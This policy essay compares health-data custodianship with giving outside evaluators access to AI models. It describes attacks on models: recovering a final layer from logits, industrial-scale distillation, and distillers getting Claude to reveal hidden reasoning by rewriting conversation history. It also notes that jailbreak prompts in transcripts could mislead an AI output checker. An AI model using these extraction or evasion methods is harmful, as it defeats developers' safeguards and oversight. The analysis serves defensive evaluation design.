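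Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes more broadly from the UK Biobank case that oversight has to continue after a custodian approves access. For records, that could mean audits, and UK Biobank's contract gives it the right to check that researchers have deleted their data. An auditor visiting a laboratory can confirm that a particular machine no longer holds a model, but can't rule out a copy on a portable drive, which could easily hold the leaked LLaMA files at about 220 gigabytes.

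So the proposal fails for models whose release would be dangerous, which are the ones it was meant for. A few government laboratories with security staff and isolated machines might be an acceptable exception, but the developer would then be relying on the laboratories' physical security much more than on the agreement.

### When another copy adds little risk

Licensed copies make more sense for models that aren't much more dangerous than those people can already download. If anyone can legally get an equally capable model for free, a leak of the closed one adds almost no marginal risk, meaning harm that becomes possible because of the extra copy. Researchers who have the weights can use any method, rerun old experiments exactly, and continue their work if the developer loses interest or dislikes the findings. Refusing them a copy removes these benefits and only partly protects the model's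 abilities from being copied, since others can train a model on its answers.

How many closed models this covers depends on how far open models lag behind them. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the gap at about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In December 2026 the best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones, and the leading laboratories have stronger models they haven't released. A closed model from 2024 is therefore very likely covered. One from late 2025 may be, if open models have caught up on the abilities that make it dangerous. The newest models and those awaiting release aren't covered.

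An average benchmark score doesn't show that an open model has caught up with a closed one on a dangerous ability. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. By July an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, an open model from China, had beaten Claude Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks, according to Özcan and colleagues. They see this as a sign of inconsistent safety standards. The benchmarks didn't measure the weapons risk, so the result doesn't show that R1 was equally dangerous, and someone who favours giving out copies can't use it to argue that Anthropic's caution achieved little. A fair test would compare how well the two models can help someone make these weapons, after fine-tuning R1 to remove its refusals, because a criminal would do that too.

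The argument also doesn't account for the developer's commercial loss. A company that still earns money from an older model won't want it on BitTorrent, even if it is harmless. Retired models are the best candidates. Copies of them would help with interpretability research and checking earlier findings, but they wouldn't help an evaluator decide whether next month's model is safe to release.

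## Keeping the model in place and answering queries

An evaluator who has to judge next month's model therefore needs to work on a copy that never leaves the developer's computers. Custodians have long handled records this way, keeping the data in place while researchers send in questions and receive answers.

### Where the question runs

In a secure research environment, which may be a locked room or a remote desktop, researchers can see the records but can't take them away. With remote execution, they can't see the records either. On OpenSAFELY, the Bennett Institute's platform for English GP records, a researcher writes code against dummy data, and the platform then runs the code on the real records. A query interface gives even less access. A user of the Australian Bureau of Statistics' TableBuilder picks the rows and columns of a table and receives slightly altered counts.

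A developer can copy all of these arrangements. It can have evaluators work in a supervised room at its offices. It can run code they submit, such as a program that reads a model's activations on 3,000 transcripts and returns one score per transcript. Most often, it gives them access to an application programming interface (API), through which their programs send prompts and collect replies, as paying customers' programs do.

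This arrangement avoids most of what went wrong with LLaMA. The developer can log every request, close an account the same day and be sure that no approved researcher has a copy that could leak. But the developer can't withhold the answers, because the evaluator needs them, and statisticians learned some time ago that answers can reveal what is being queried.

### How harmless answers reveal records

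Suppose a custodian holds the HIV status of three patients and will only tell researchers how many patients in a given pair are positive. The answer is one for Ann and Bob, one for Bob and Cara, and two for Ann and Cara. Each answer covers two patients, but together they show that Ann and Cara are positive and Bob is not.

Adding a little error to each answer doesn't help much. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim modelled a database as a column of n zeros and ones, one digit per person, and let a user ask how many ones there are in any group she chooses. They proved that if the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, she can recover nearly the whole column with roughly n(log n)² random questions and an ordinary amount of computing. For 10,000 patients the square root is 100, so NHS England's practice of rounding counts to the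 nearest 5 would offer little protection against a user who could ask about any group, as often as she liked. The rounding works for NHS England because researchers produce few tables and a person checks them.

The standard remedy is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. It requires that

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S]

Here D is the dataset, and D′ is the same dataset with one person's record added or removed. M is the procedure that produces the answer, and it must involve some randomness. S is any set of possible answers, Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so one person's participation can make any answer at most 11 per cent more likely.

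For a count, a custodian can meet this condition by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 in this case. That barely changes a count of 4,000 admissions but obscures a count of 3. The ε values of successive answers add up in the worst case, so custodians set a limit on the total and stop answering when a user reaches it. A hundred answers at 0.1 each add up to 10, and e to the power 10 is about 22,000, which is too loose a bound to protect anyone. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census.

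### What a privacy budget leaves unprotected

Dwork often explains the limits of this promise with the example of a smoker. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the smoker's insurer raises his premium. The study has harmed him, but differential privacy hasn't failed, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record. Differential privacy hides whatever depends on one person and reveals general patterns. This is ideal for a health custodian, since the purpose of medical research is to find those patterns.

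In a closed model, the general pattern learned from the training data is what needs protecting. The ability to write a working break-in tool doesn't come from any one document, so a model trained with strict differential privacy could still have that ability and demonstrate it to anyone who asked. Hurel and colleagues recommend differential privacy as a control against outsiders who try to reconstruct a model's capabilities, but they specify it "for data". It can keep an evaluator from learning about a person in the training set, but it doesn't hide what the model learned from the data as a whole.

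A developer could try to apply the formula to the ability itself. Let D be a model that can design a certain toxin, D′ a model that can't, and S all the transcripts that would lead an evaluator to report the ability. Suppose the evaluator's test gives a false positive on the incapable model 5 per cent of the time. With ε at 0.1, the test can detect the ability in the capable model at most 5.5 per cent of the time, so the budget hides the ability but makes the evaluation nearly useless. With ε at 3, the ceiling passes 100 per cent and the formula no longer limits the detection rate. A study of weekend deaths doesn't face this conflict because the researcher has no need to know about any particular patient, whereas an evaluator of dangerous abilities wants to know the fact that the budget would hide.

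The nearest thing to a budget for capability comes from research on copying image classifiers. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), by Adam Dziedzic and colleagues, uses tools from differential privacy to estimate how much each query reveals. The user's computer must then solve a puzzle before it can read the answer, with harder puzzles for more revealing queries. This increased the computation needed to copy a model by up to 100 times, while regular users needed at most twice as much as before. However, a well-funded rival can buy the extra computing power, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between answers about cookery and answers about pathogens. A capability budget would need a unit of dangerous ability that can be added up across answers, and nobody appears to have found one.

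### Reading part of a model from its logits

Some of a model's secrets are like records, and outsiders can recover them much as Dinur and Nissim described. At its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d numbers, the hidden vector, by a fixed table of weights to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than d. In the first LLaMA models, for example, the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens, while d ranged from 4,096 to 8,192.

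Suppose a model has only five tokens and a d of 2. Its table has five rows, with the weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1). One prompt produces the hidden vector (3, 1), so the logits are 3, 1, 4, 7 and 2. Another produces (1, 2), with logits of 1, 2, 3, 4 and −1. A third produces (2, −1), with logits of 2, −1, 1, 3 and 3, which is the first list minus the second. Every later list of logits will also be a weighted sum of the first two, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. Someone who sees only the logits can therefore work out that d is 2. She can also work out the table, except for multiplication by an unknown two-by-two matrix that no number of answers will reveal.

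*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that this works on commercial products. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models. Finding that ada's width d is 1,024 cost about $1, and recovering its whole last layer cost $4. For babbage, whose width is 2,048, the same steps cost $2 and $12. Finding the width cost $200 for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and $800 for another. They estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it, to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked them not to publish the ones for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

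No commercial API was known to provide complete lists of logits, but the attack reconstructed them from two optional features, one that reported the probabilities of likely tokens and one that let users raise or lower a token's chances. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Each defence takes something away from honest users. Removing the setting that adjusts a token's probability would stop this version of the attack, but researchers have used that setting to steer a model's text and to imitate fine-tuning. Forbidding the two features in the same request makes the attack about ten times as expensive, and users can still use each one separately. Adding noise to the logits would also work, but it would reduce accuracy somewhat. The statisticians' remedy therefore works well for this one secret, because users don't need to know a model's width.

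The attack recovered one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below it, because those don't combine in this simple linear way. They knew of no immediate practical consequence of learning that one layer. The result matters for evaluators mainly because developers can cite it as a reason to withhold logits. That reason is weak when the evaluator is a vetted organisation under contract, since the most it is likely to learn this way is a trade secret about the model's dimensions.

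### Training another model on the replies

A rival can gain a model's abilities without access to its weights or even its logits. In distillation, the rival collects the model's replies to many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In 2025, as Hurel and colleagues recount, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. OpenAI was alleging misuse of the ordinary API, not a break-in.

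In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, aimed at coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot AI accounted for over 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000, but in some of them it asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, and in others it had Claude grade answers so that DeepSeek could use the grades in training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

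In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of their strategy. Later that month OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that began in early July and targeted protected reasoning, the record of a model's working that OpenAI withholds from users. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing the text and didn't break the encryption.

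The attributions deserve some caution. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. OpenAI linked part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence. The agencies' account of DeepSeek covers late 2024 to mid-2025 but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models copied, and those came out in August and September 2025. Whether distillation works is not in doubt, because academics have done it openly.

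The best-known small example is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sent 59,029 questions to one of Google's Gemini models and collected its reasoning and answers. They picked 1,000 of these for quality, difficulty and variety, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end processors. Qwen solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition before the training and 15 after it. It solved 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Gemini itself solved 18. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, Qwen's score rose from 49.0 to 59.6 per cent.

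This doesn't show that 1,000 replies are enough to transfer every ability from one model to another. Qwen was already good at mathematics, and only about 54 per cent of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the traces probably taught it to use knowledge it already had. A student model that knows no virology would need far more replies to learn it. DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size was trained on 800,000 examples and scored 72.6 per cent on the competition, against 56.7 per cent for s1. But many of the people a developer worries about will also start from a strong open model, and may need to add only a little to it.

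### What a daily limit on data can stop

A cap on how much data may leave is a defence that doesn't require anyone to understand the content. If a model's weights fill a terabyte and the developer lets 10 megabytes out a day, copying the weights out would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. The table applies the same cap to other things someone might want to take, assuming each exchange or reasoning trace fills 20 kilobytes.

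| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 TB | 274 years |
| The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported | 320 GB | 88 years |
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges | 3 GB | 300 days |
| All 59,029 traces collected for s1 | 1.2 GB | 118 days |
| The 1,000 traces used to train s1 | 20 MB | 2 days |
| A prompt that defeats the safeguards | 2 KB | Under a minute |

So a cap protects weights very well and protects well against industrial copying, but it does very little against the extraction of a small, well-chosen set of replies. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on all 59,000 traces gave no substantial gain over training on their selected 1,000, while 1,000 picked at random did much worse. The value of what leaves depends more on which examples are chosen than on how many there are, so a developer can't gauge it by counting bytes, or even answers.

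A cap also has to apply to people rather than accounts. If 24,000 accounts could each extract 10 megabytes a day, they could extract all 16 million exchanges in about 32 hours. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Evaluators are much easier to limit because the developer knows who they are and how many there are. Vetting is more useful for enforcing a cap than for judging an applicant's purpose.

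### Which kinds of access carry which risks

Developers who want to go beyond one cap for everybody can start from the matrix by Hurel and colleagues, published in May 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It rests on three workshops and on consultations, with 39 experts in all. They sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories:

- model theft, which includes both stealing weights and distillation
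- capability reconstruction, or learning enough about how the developer trained a model to build a similar one
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden trigger
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, where someone uses a stolen login
- access persistence, where an account still works after it should have closed

The matrix also has a column for weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to do real harm, which Hurel and colleagues treat as a possible result of the others. A high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. Medium means that the access helps the attacker without being the main route, and low means that it contributes little. A dash marks combinations that they considered not applicable. These are the ratings for the kinds of access that evaluators are most likely to discuss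 with a developer:

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
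| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and at least one looks too low. They rate queries only medium for theft, although that category includes distillation, which is done mainly through queries. By their own definition, the rating should be high. The problem may be that the category combines two very different crimes, since stealing the weights gives someone the whole model, while distillation only lets them imitate some of its abilities.

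The matrix also rates access in general, but a developer needs to know how much risk an evaluator adds. Once a model is on sale, any customer can query it, and a vetted evaluator with the same access makes distillation no easier. She adds risk when she gets something that customers don't, above all the model's full written reasoning, which distillers sought in several of the 2026 campaigns. The two main frameworks disagree on where to place this reasoning. Charnock and colleagues include written reasoning in their lowest level of access, AL1, while Hurel and colleagues place the raw version at AL2. They can both be right, because an evaluator needs to read the reasoning to tell a model that can't do a task from one that won't, and the developer has good reason to limit how much of it she downloads. Letting her read it on the developer's system, without bulk export, would meet both needs.

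### What the defences cost researchers

The obvious defences can hinder evaluators when combined. If a developer withholds token probabilities, an evaluator looking for an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries has to query it repeatedly until the answer appears. At 1,000 queries a day, that takes about ten days on average, longer than outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits can prevent evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. Working on site reduces the risk of bulk copying, but the developer's staff have to spend time supervising. Visitors also remember what they learn, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

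Developers have recently added defences specifically against distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes combining model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. A 99 per cent cut would reduce 16 million exchanges to 160,000, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

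One of Anthropic's changes shows how closely the needs of distillers and researchers can match. The API sends users Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, and their programs send the blocks back with the next message so that Claude can continue its reasoning. Distillers found that they could get Claude to print the hidden reasoning by rewriting the earlier part of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if anything before such a block has changed. The rule covers every API account on the two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it covers only accounts opened since the end of August 2026. Users can avoid the error by letting the API drop the reasoning.

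Safety researchers also rewrite conversations. To test whether a user's remark made a model behave deceptively, a researcher would change the remark, keep everything else fixed and compare the results. Under the new rule she can't keep the earlier reasoning fixed, so she can't run part of the experiment. A developer could exempt named evaluators, since a handful of organisations with contracts are unlikely to run a fraudulent account network.

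Systems that detect misuse could also flag legitimate evaluators. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive prompts focused on one narrow ability, and the three US agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. Both descriptions fit an evaluator with five days to run a hacking benchmark. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false-alarm rate of Anthropic's detectors at under 0.1 per cent, but adds that a legitimate user may have to pay for a request that the system blocks. The low average is less reassuring for evaluators than for other customers, because any false alarms will tend to fall on traffic like theirs.

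An evaluator can tell when a request is blocked, but the agencies also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the stolen data less valuable. If a developer mistook an evaluator for a distiller and did this, the evaluator would unknowingly measure a weakened model and might report that it was safe. Statisticians also alter their answers, but they can publish the amount of noise so that researchers can allow for it, whereas an evaluator can't correct for a secret alteration.

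In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that downgraded certain requests, then changed course after criticism (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In the apology that Willison (2026) quotes, the company explained that invisible safeguards had let it release the model quickly with few false positives, because users can probe a visible safeguard, which therefore has to be more robust. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that users would see every time a flagged request went to an older model. There are real arguments for and against hidden safeguards for ordinary customers, but there is little case for them in evaluation, so an access agreement should forbid the developer from secretly changing the answers an evaluator receives.

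### Fine-tuning without holding the weights

Evaluators who want to retrain a model need more than a question-and-answer interface. Hurel and colleagues give the ability to change a model's internals more high ratings than any other kind of access. These ratings partly reflect the risk that someone tampers with the version everybody uses. A developer can avoid this risk by hosting a separate copy for the evaluator on its own servers. The evaluator uploads training examples, the developer's machines run the training, and the evaluator queries the result without holding the weights. Hurel and colleagues include this kind of sandboxed fine-tuning among their recommended controls.

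Developers may eventually want these interfaces for their own security. As their models become more valuable and their staff grows, they will find it harder to trust every employee with the weights and training methods. Tools that let engineers retrain a model without being able to steal it would limit the damage a spy among them could do, and would be safe to give to evaluators for the same reason. Giving evaluators access could add only modest risk. If 1,000 employees use the interface, adding 200 outsiders who are no less trustworthy increases the number of people who could abuse it by a fifth.

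This is a forecast about incentives, and developers could act too late to help anyone evaluating models now. They would also design the tools for their own engineers, whose work may not involve the activations that a lie detector needs. Fine-tuning through an interface can still remove a model's refusals, so the developer would have to log the training examples as well as the queries. The developer could easily delete the retrained model when the evaluation ends, because the only copy is on its own servers.

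## Checking results before they leave

Deleting a retrained model is easy, but the evaluator also wants to take her findings with her, and someone has to review them first. Data custodians call this output checking. Each file stays at a review point, called the airlock, until a checker clears it.

### How a checker clears a table

Suppose a team wants to publish how many people three hospitals treated for a rare infection, and the data custodian only allows counts of ten or more.

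| Hospital | Patients | After one suppression | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 48 | 48 | * |
| East | 3 | * | * |
| West | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Total | 112 | 112 | 112 |

If the checker removes only East's 3, any reader can recover it by subtracting 48 and 61 from 112. Griffiths, Greci and colleagues (2019) therefore advise in the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* that checkers usually need to suppress a second cell. If the checker also removes North's figure, a reader can work out only that North and East treated 51 people between them.

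The checker also has to compare the table with whatever the team released before. If an earlier table listed 58 patients under the age of 90 at West, a reader could subtract that from the 61 in the new table and learn that West treated three people aged 90 or over, even though both counts pass the threshold.

A statistic can meet the minimum count and still reveal information about a person or firm. Suppose 13 oil refiners have a combined turnover of £1,000 million, of which one firm earns £600 million, a second £300 million and the other eleven £100 million between them. The second firm can subtract its own figure from the total and conclude that the largest earns at most £700 million. Checkers guard against this with a dominance rule, which blocks publication of a total if one firm's share exceeds a limit, often 40 per cent. Statistics Denmark's *SDC Output checking* also includes a rule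 against group disclosure. For example, a report that all 14 patients at a clinic tested positive would meet the minimum count but reveal every patient's result.

The threshold of ten is a convention. A total must cover at least three firms, because if it covers only two, each can work out the other's share. Custodians use thresholds from 3 to 30. Ritchie points out in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (2022) that checking relies heavily on the threshold, and Griffiths and colleagues want checkers to use judgement as well. For example, a national table can often show two or three cases of a rare cancer, because nobody could tell who those people are.

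They also recommend that two checkers work independently and then decide together. At least one must have had no part in the analysis, and the pairs should change, since two people who keep making the same mistake may never notice it.

These rules work for records because the checker knows whom she is protecting, and including more people in a statistic usually makes each one harder to identify.

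### What an evaluator wants to take out

The results of research on AI models can contain three kinds of hazard: personal data, such as a phone number the model memorised in training; the developer's secrets, such as the model's size or hidden instructions; and dangerous knowledge, such as a working method for making a toxin. A single transcript can contain all three, but a privacy specialist, the developer's staff and a toxicologist might each find only one.

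The table lists what a checker would have to detect in each kind of output. One row covers directions in activation space, which are lists of numbers that a researcher adds to a layer's activations to strengthen or weaken some behaviour, such as refusing requests.

| Output | What the checker would have to detect | Why a count or threshold fails |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Memorised personal details, hidden instructions, usable help with a weapon or a break-in | One sentence in thousands of pages can do the harm |
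| Prompts that defeat safeguards | Whether the prompt works, on which models and for which requests | A prompt that works more widely is more dangerous |
| Activation records | Text that someone could reconstruct from the numbers, and details of the model's design | The quantity of numbers doesn't indicate what they encode |
| Directions in activation space | Which behaviour changes when someone applies the direction | The list is equally long whether it controls refusals or rhymes |
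| Fine-tuned weights | Everything the model can do, and any data that it stores | The danger isn't in any one number that a checker could remove |

Transcripts resemble log files, the running records of analysts' sessions, which statistical checkers already turn down. Griffiths and colleagues advise against releasing log files because they are hard to follow and include results that nobody needs to publish. Custodians instead ask the analyst to select a few results and explain them. An evaluator can partly do the same, but another expert who wants to know whether the model really helped with an attack has to read its output.

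A figure about 10,000 patients is usually safer to release than a figure about 10, but a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is more dangerous the more kinds of request it unlocks. The checker may also be unable to judge the prompt by reading it, since a string that looks like gibberish can still affect a model. She has to run it on this model and on others.

Activation records are too large for anyone to read. The largest original LLaMA model has 8,192 activations per token in each layer, so a 1,000-token transcript produces about 8 million numbers from one layer. The format of the records alone reveals the model's width, which is the number of activations per token in a layer.

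Separate releases can also combine, as the two tables of West's patients did. An evaluator could take out ten transcripts over several weeks, each describing one harmless-looking step in making a toxin. The checker therefore needs a record of all earlier releases and must know enough chemistry to see how the steps fit together.

### Trained models at the airlock

Custodians faced part of this problem when researchers began asking to take trained models out of secure environments. In *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities*, Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) found that existing guidelines did not satisfactorily cover such requests.

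Checkers generally pass an ordinary regression after a brief look, because even a very large one has perhaps a hundred coefficients, which rarely reveal anything about one person. A machine-learning model may have millions of parameters in a file that people can't read. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* explains that some kinds of model routinely store a few training records in that file. A dishonest researcher could also hide a patient's scan there, and checkers have no established way to find it. Accidental leaks are hard to define, because an attacker may recover an imperfect copy of a training image and custodians have not agreed how close a copy must be to count as disclosure.

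The *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, September 2022) set out draft recommendations from a UK project, GRAIMATTER, for checking trained models before they leave. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Swedish research institute RISE, summarises the main ones. The custodian withholds part of the data from the research team and attacks the finished model before it leaves. One attack, membership inference, tries to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be revealing, for example if everyone in the data has HIV. GRAIMATTER recommended attacks because researchers can't predict a model's safety from its settings. In its experiments, many settings that looked safe on one dataset proved highly unsafe on others.

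*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, free software that grew out of this work. It warns researchers about risky settings before they train a model. For instance, a decision tree sorts patients into smaller and smaller groups, and a common default allows a group of one. The custodian can set a higher minimum, so the old counting rule still works here.

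After training, SACRO-ML runs attacks on the model. One attack takes a record with a missing value, such as a diagnosis, and tries every possible value to find the one that makes the model most confident. If this finds the right diagnosis for 30 per cent of people in the training data and 20 per cent of people held back from it, the ratio is 1.5. Smith and colleagues treat any ratio above 1 as a leak. They use a ratio because any useful model allows some correct guesses about people outside its training data.

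All these tests check for personal data. An evaluator could fine-tune a model on published hacking tools, pass every test because the training set contains no patient data, and leave with a model that can break into networks.

### The draft European guidelines

The legal standard for personal data is changing too. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on anonymous data. It took comments until October 30, according to Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026). The guidelines matter because the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous data.

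Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data are anonymous if no combination of values is unique to one person, nobody can link the data to other records about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual from the data. Data that fail any of these three criteria need further analysis. The EDPB treats an AI model as a kind of aggregate, from which a user might extract facts about an individual by prompting.

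For models, the inference criterion matters most, and the draft describes a way to test it. Like differential privacy, the test compares results produced with and without one person's record. If someone can infer John Smith's diagnosis only from the model trained on his record, the model is disclosing something about him. If the inference works equally well without his record, it doesn't count as disclosure, just as the study that raised the smoker's premium didn't. An attack can succeed even if it works on only one person in the dataset, but the attacker must have good reason to know which person that is.

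Whether data are anonymous also depends on who receives them. Patient records without names may be anonymous to a laboratory that knows nothing else about the patients, but the hospital that treated them can still identify them. A developer could apply the same idea to all three hazards, for example by clearing a transcript for a government testing institute but not for publication.

### What a failed attack proves

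Brännvall and colleagues wrote their paper partly because the draft asks custodians to document their tests without explaining how to tell a good test from a bad one. They distinguish five forms of release: individual records, aggregate statistics, synthetic data, model weights, and a query service. A custodian can withdraw only the query service, and even then cannot take back the answers it has already given.

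They also sort the evidence for a safe release into three types. Formal evidence is a mathematical guarantee, such as differential privacy, which holds against every attack but makes a model less accurate. Empirical evidence is the result of attacking the output. Indirect evidence is information about how researchers built the model. Findata, the Finnish authority for reusing health data, collects it through a form with 28 questions, one of which asks whether anyone has tested the model against attacks. Indirect evidence takes little effort to collect and can show that a model is probably unsafe, but not that it is safe.

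Empirical evidence has a similar weakness. If an attack fails, perhaps the model leaks nothing, or perhaps the attack was too weak. Suppose a tester runs membership inference on 1,000 training records, and the attack flags one record in a thousand by mistake when nothing leaks. She should expect about one false flag. The chance of four or more is

1 − Σ C(1000, j) × 0.001ʲ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ʲ ≈ 1.9 per cent

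where the sum runs over j from 0 to 3, and C(1000, j) is the number of ways to pick j records out of 1,000. The chance of three or more is 8.0 per cent. By the usual 5 per cent standard, she therefore needs four flags before she can say that the model leaks. The next table shows how often she gets them if some records really do leak and the attack catches every one.

| Records that leak | Chance of four or more flags |
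|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 100% |

A model that exposes two people will therefore pass about three times in four, even with a perfect attack. If the attack catches only half of the leaking records, 12 have to leak before the tester has a 95 per cent chance of noticing, and if it catches a tenth, 67 do. A bigger test doesn't solve this, because although the tester could detect a smaller share with 100,000 records and a perfect attack, that share would still be about 36 people, but the draft guidelines require the risk to be insignificant for every individual.

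Actual attacks are far from perfect, and their results depend on how the tester runs them. In an earlier study by some of the RISE team, one attack identified 12.9 per cent of training records while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of others, but it needed 64 comparison models trained for the purpose. With eight, one version identified 9.2 per cent and another 2.7 per cent. Averages can also hide the people most at risk. Brännvall and colleagues cite a case in which an attack identified 4 per cent of records overall but the most exposed record 99.9 per cent of the time.

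Their remedy is to treat the test like a laboratory instrument. Before anyone relies on it, somebody should establish the smallest leak it can reliably find, whether it tends to err in one direction, and how uncertain its results are. EU rules on residues in food-producing animals already require this kind of evidence, and allow a screening method only if it wrongly passes at most 5 per cent of bad samples. For a model, the tester can insert her own test records, called canaries, into the training data. If the attack misses half of the canaries, she has little reason to trust its results on the real records.

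The argument is convincing but will be hard to put into practice. A chemist can validate a method on a reference sample and expect the next sample to behave the same way, but a privacy attack that works on one model and dataset may fail on another. Brännvall and colleagues did not test any methods for this paper, and they hope someone will build an open library of cases with known leaks.

A developer can use the same idea for dangerous knowledge without waiting for the library. It can slip passages that experts have already judged hazardous into a batch of transcripts and count how many the checkers catch.

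### AI models as checkers

People can't read every transcript from a large evaluation, so developers will want to have a language model do it. Statisticians already automate some of their checking. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) presents SACRO, a relative of SACRO-ML that checks tables, plots and statistical models. The software runs the routine tests, the researcher chooses how to fix any problem, and a human checker approves the result. Its designers avoided fully automatic rules, which they call brittle. Such rules can miss what someone could learn by subtracting one table from another.

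A language model would have a harder task than SACRO. The error rates above come from tests for leaked training records, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often a language model would overlook a recipe for a toxin. Suppose an evaluation produces 10,000 transcripts, ten of them dangerous, and the checking model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless transcripts and misses one dangerous transcript in ten. People would then read about 109 transcripts instead of 10,000, but one dangerous transcript would be released. These rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure the true ones with planted passages.

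Transcripts from safety research are also unusually hard for a language model to check. Some contain prompts that evaluators wrote to mislead language models, and a prompt that misleads the model under test may also mislead a checker built on the same model. Running the checker twice wouldn't help much, because it would likely make the same mistakes both times. An AI checker is therefore more useful for deciding which files people should read first than for clearing files without human review.

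### Which results can leave

Rules still work for scores and aggregate statistics, which can carry little information. A success rate on 200 fixed tasks has only 201 possible values, or less than 8 bits of information. Fifty such scores come to under 50 bytes, too little to smuggle out a 2-kilobyte attack prompt. A developer can agree on the tasks, the number of scores and the rounding in advance, and a script can then check that the file matches. If a statistic describes real people, the minimum count still applies. A score may still reveal that the model has a dangerous ability, but the evaluation is meant to find that out.

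Experts need to check transcripts and attack prompts, and each hazard needs a different expert. The evaluator can reduce their work by asking to release only a few excerpts and leaving the rest on the developer's servers, where other approved experts can read it.

Reviewers also need to use judgement about releasing directions in activation space, though the risk is probably small. A direction is specific to the model it came from, so it is of little use to anyone without access to that model's internals. If the weights later leaked, a direction that switches off refusals would save whoever obtained them some effort, but they could already remove refusals easily by fine-tuning.

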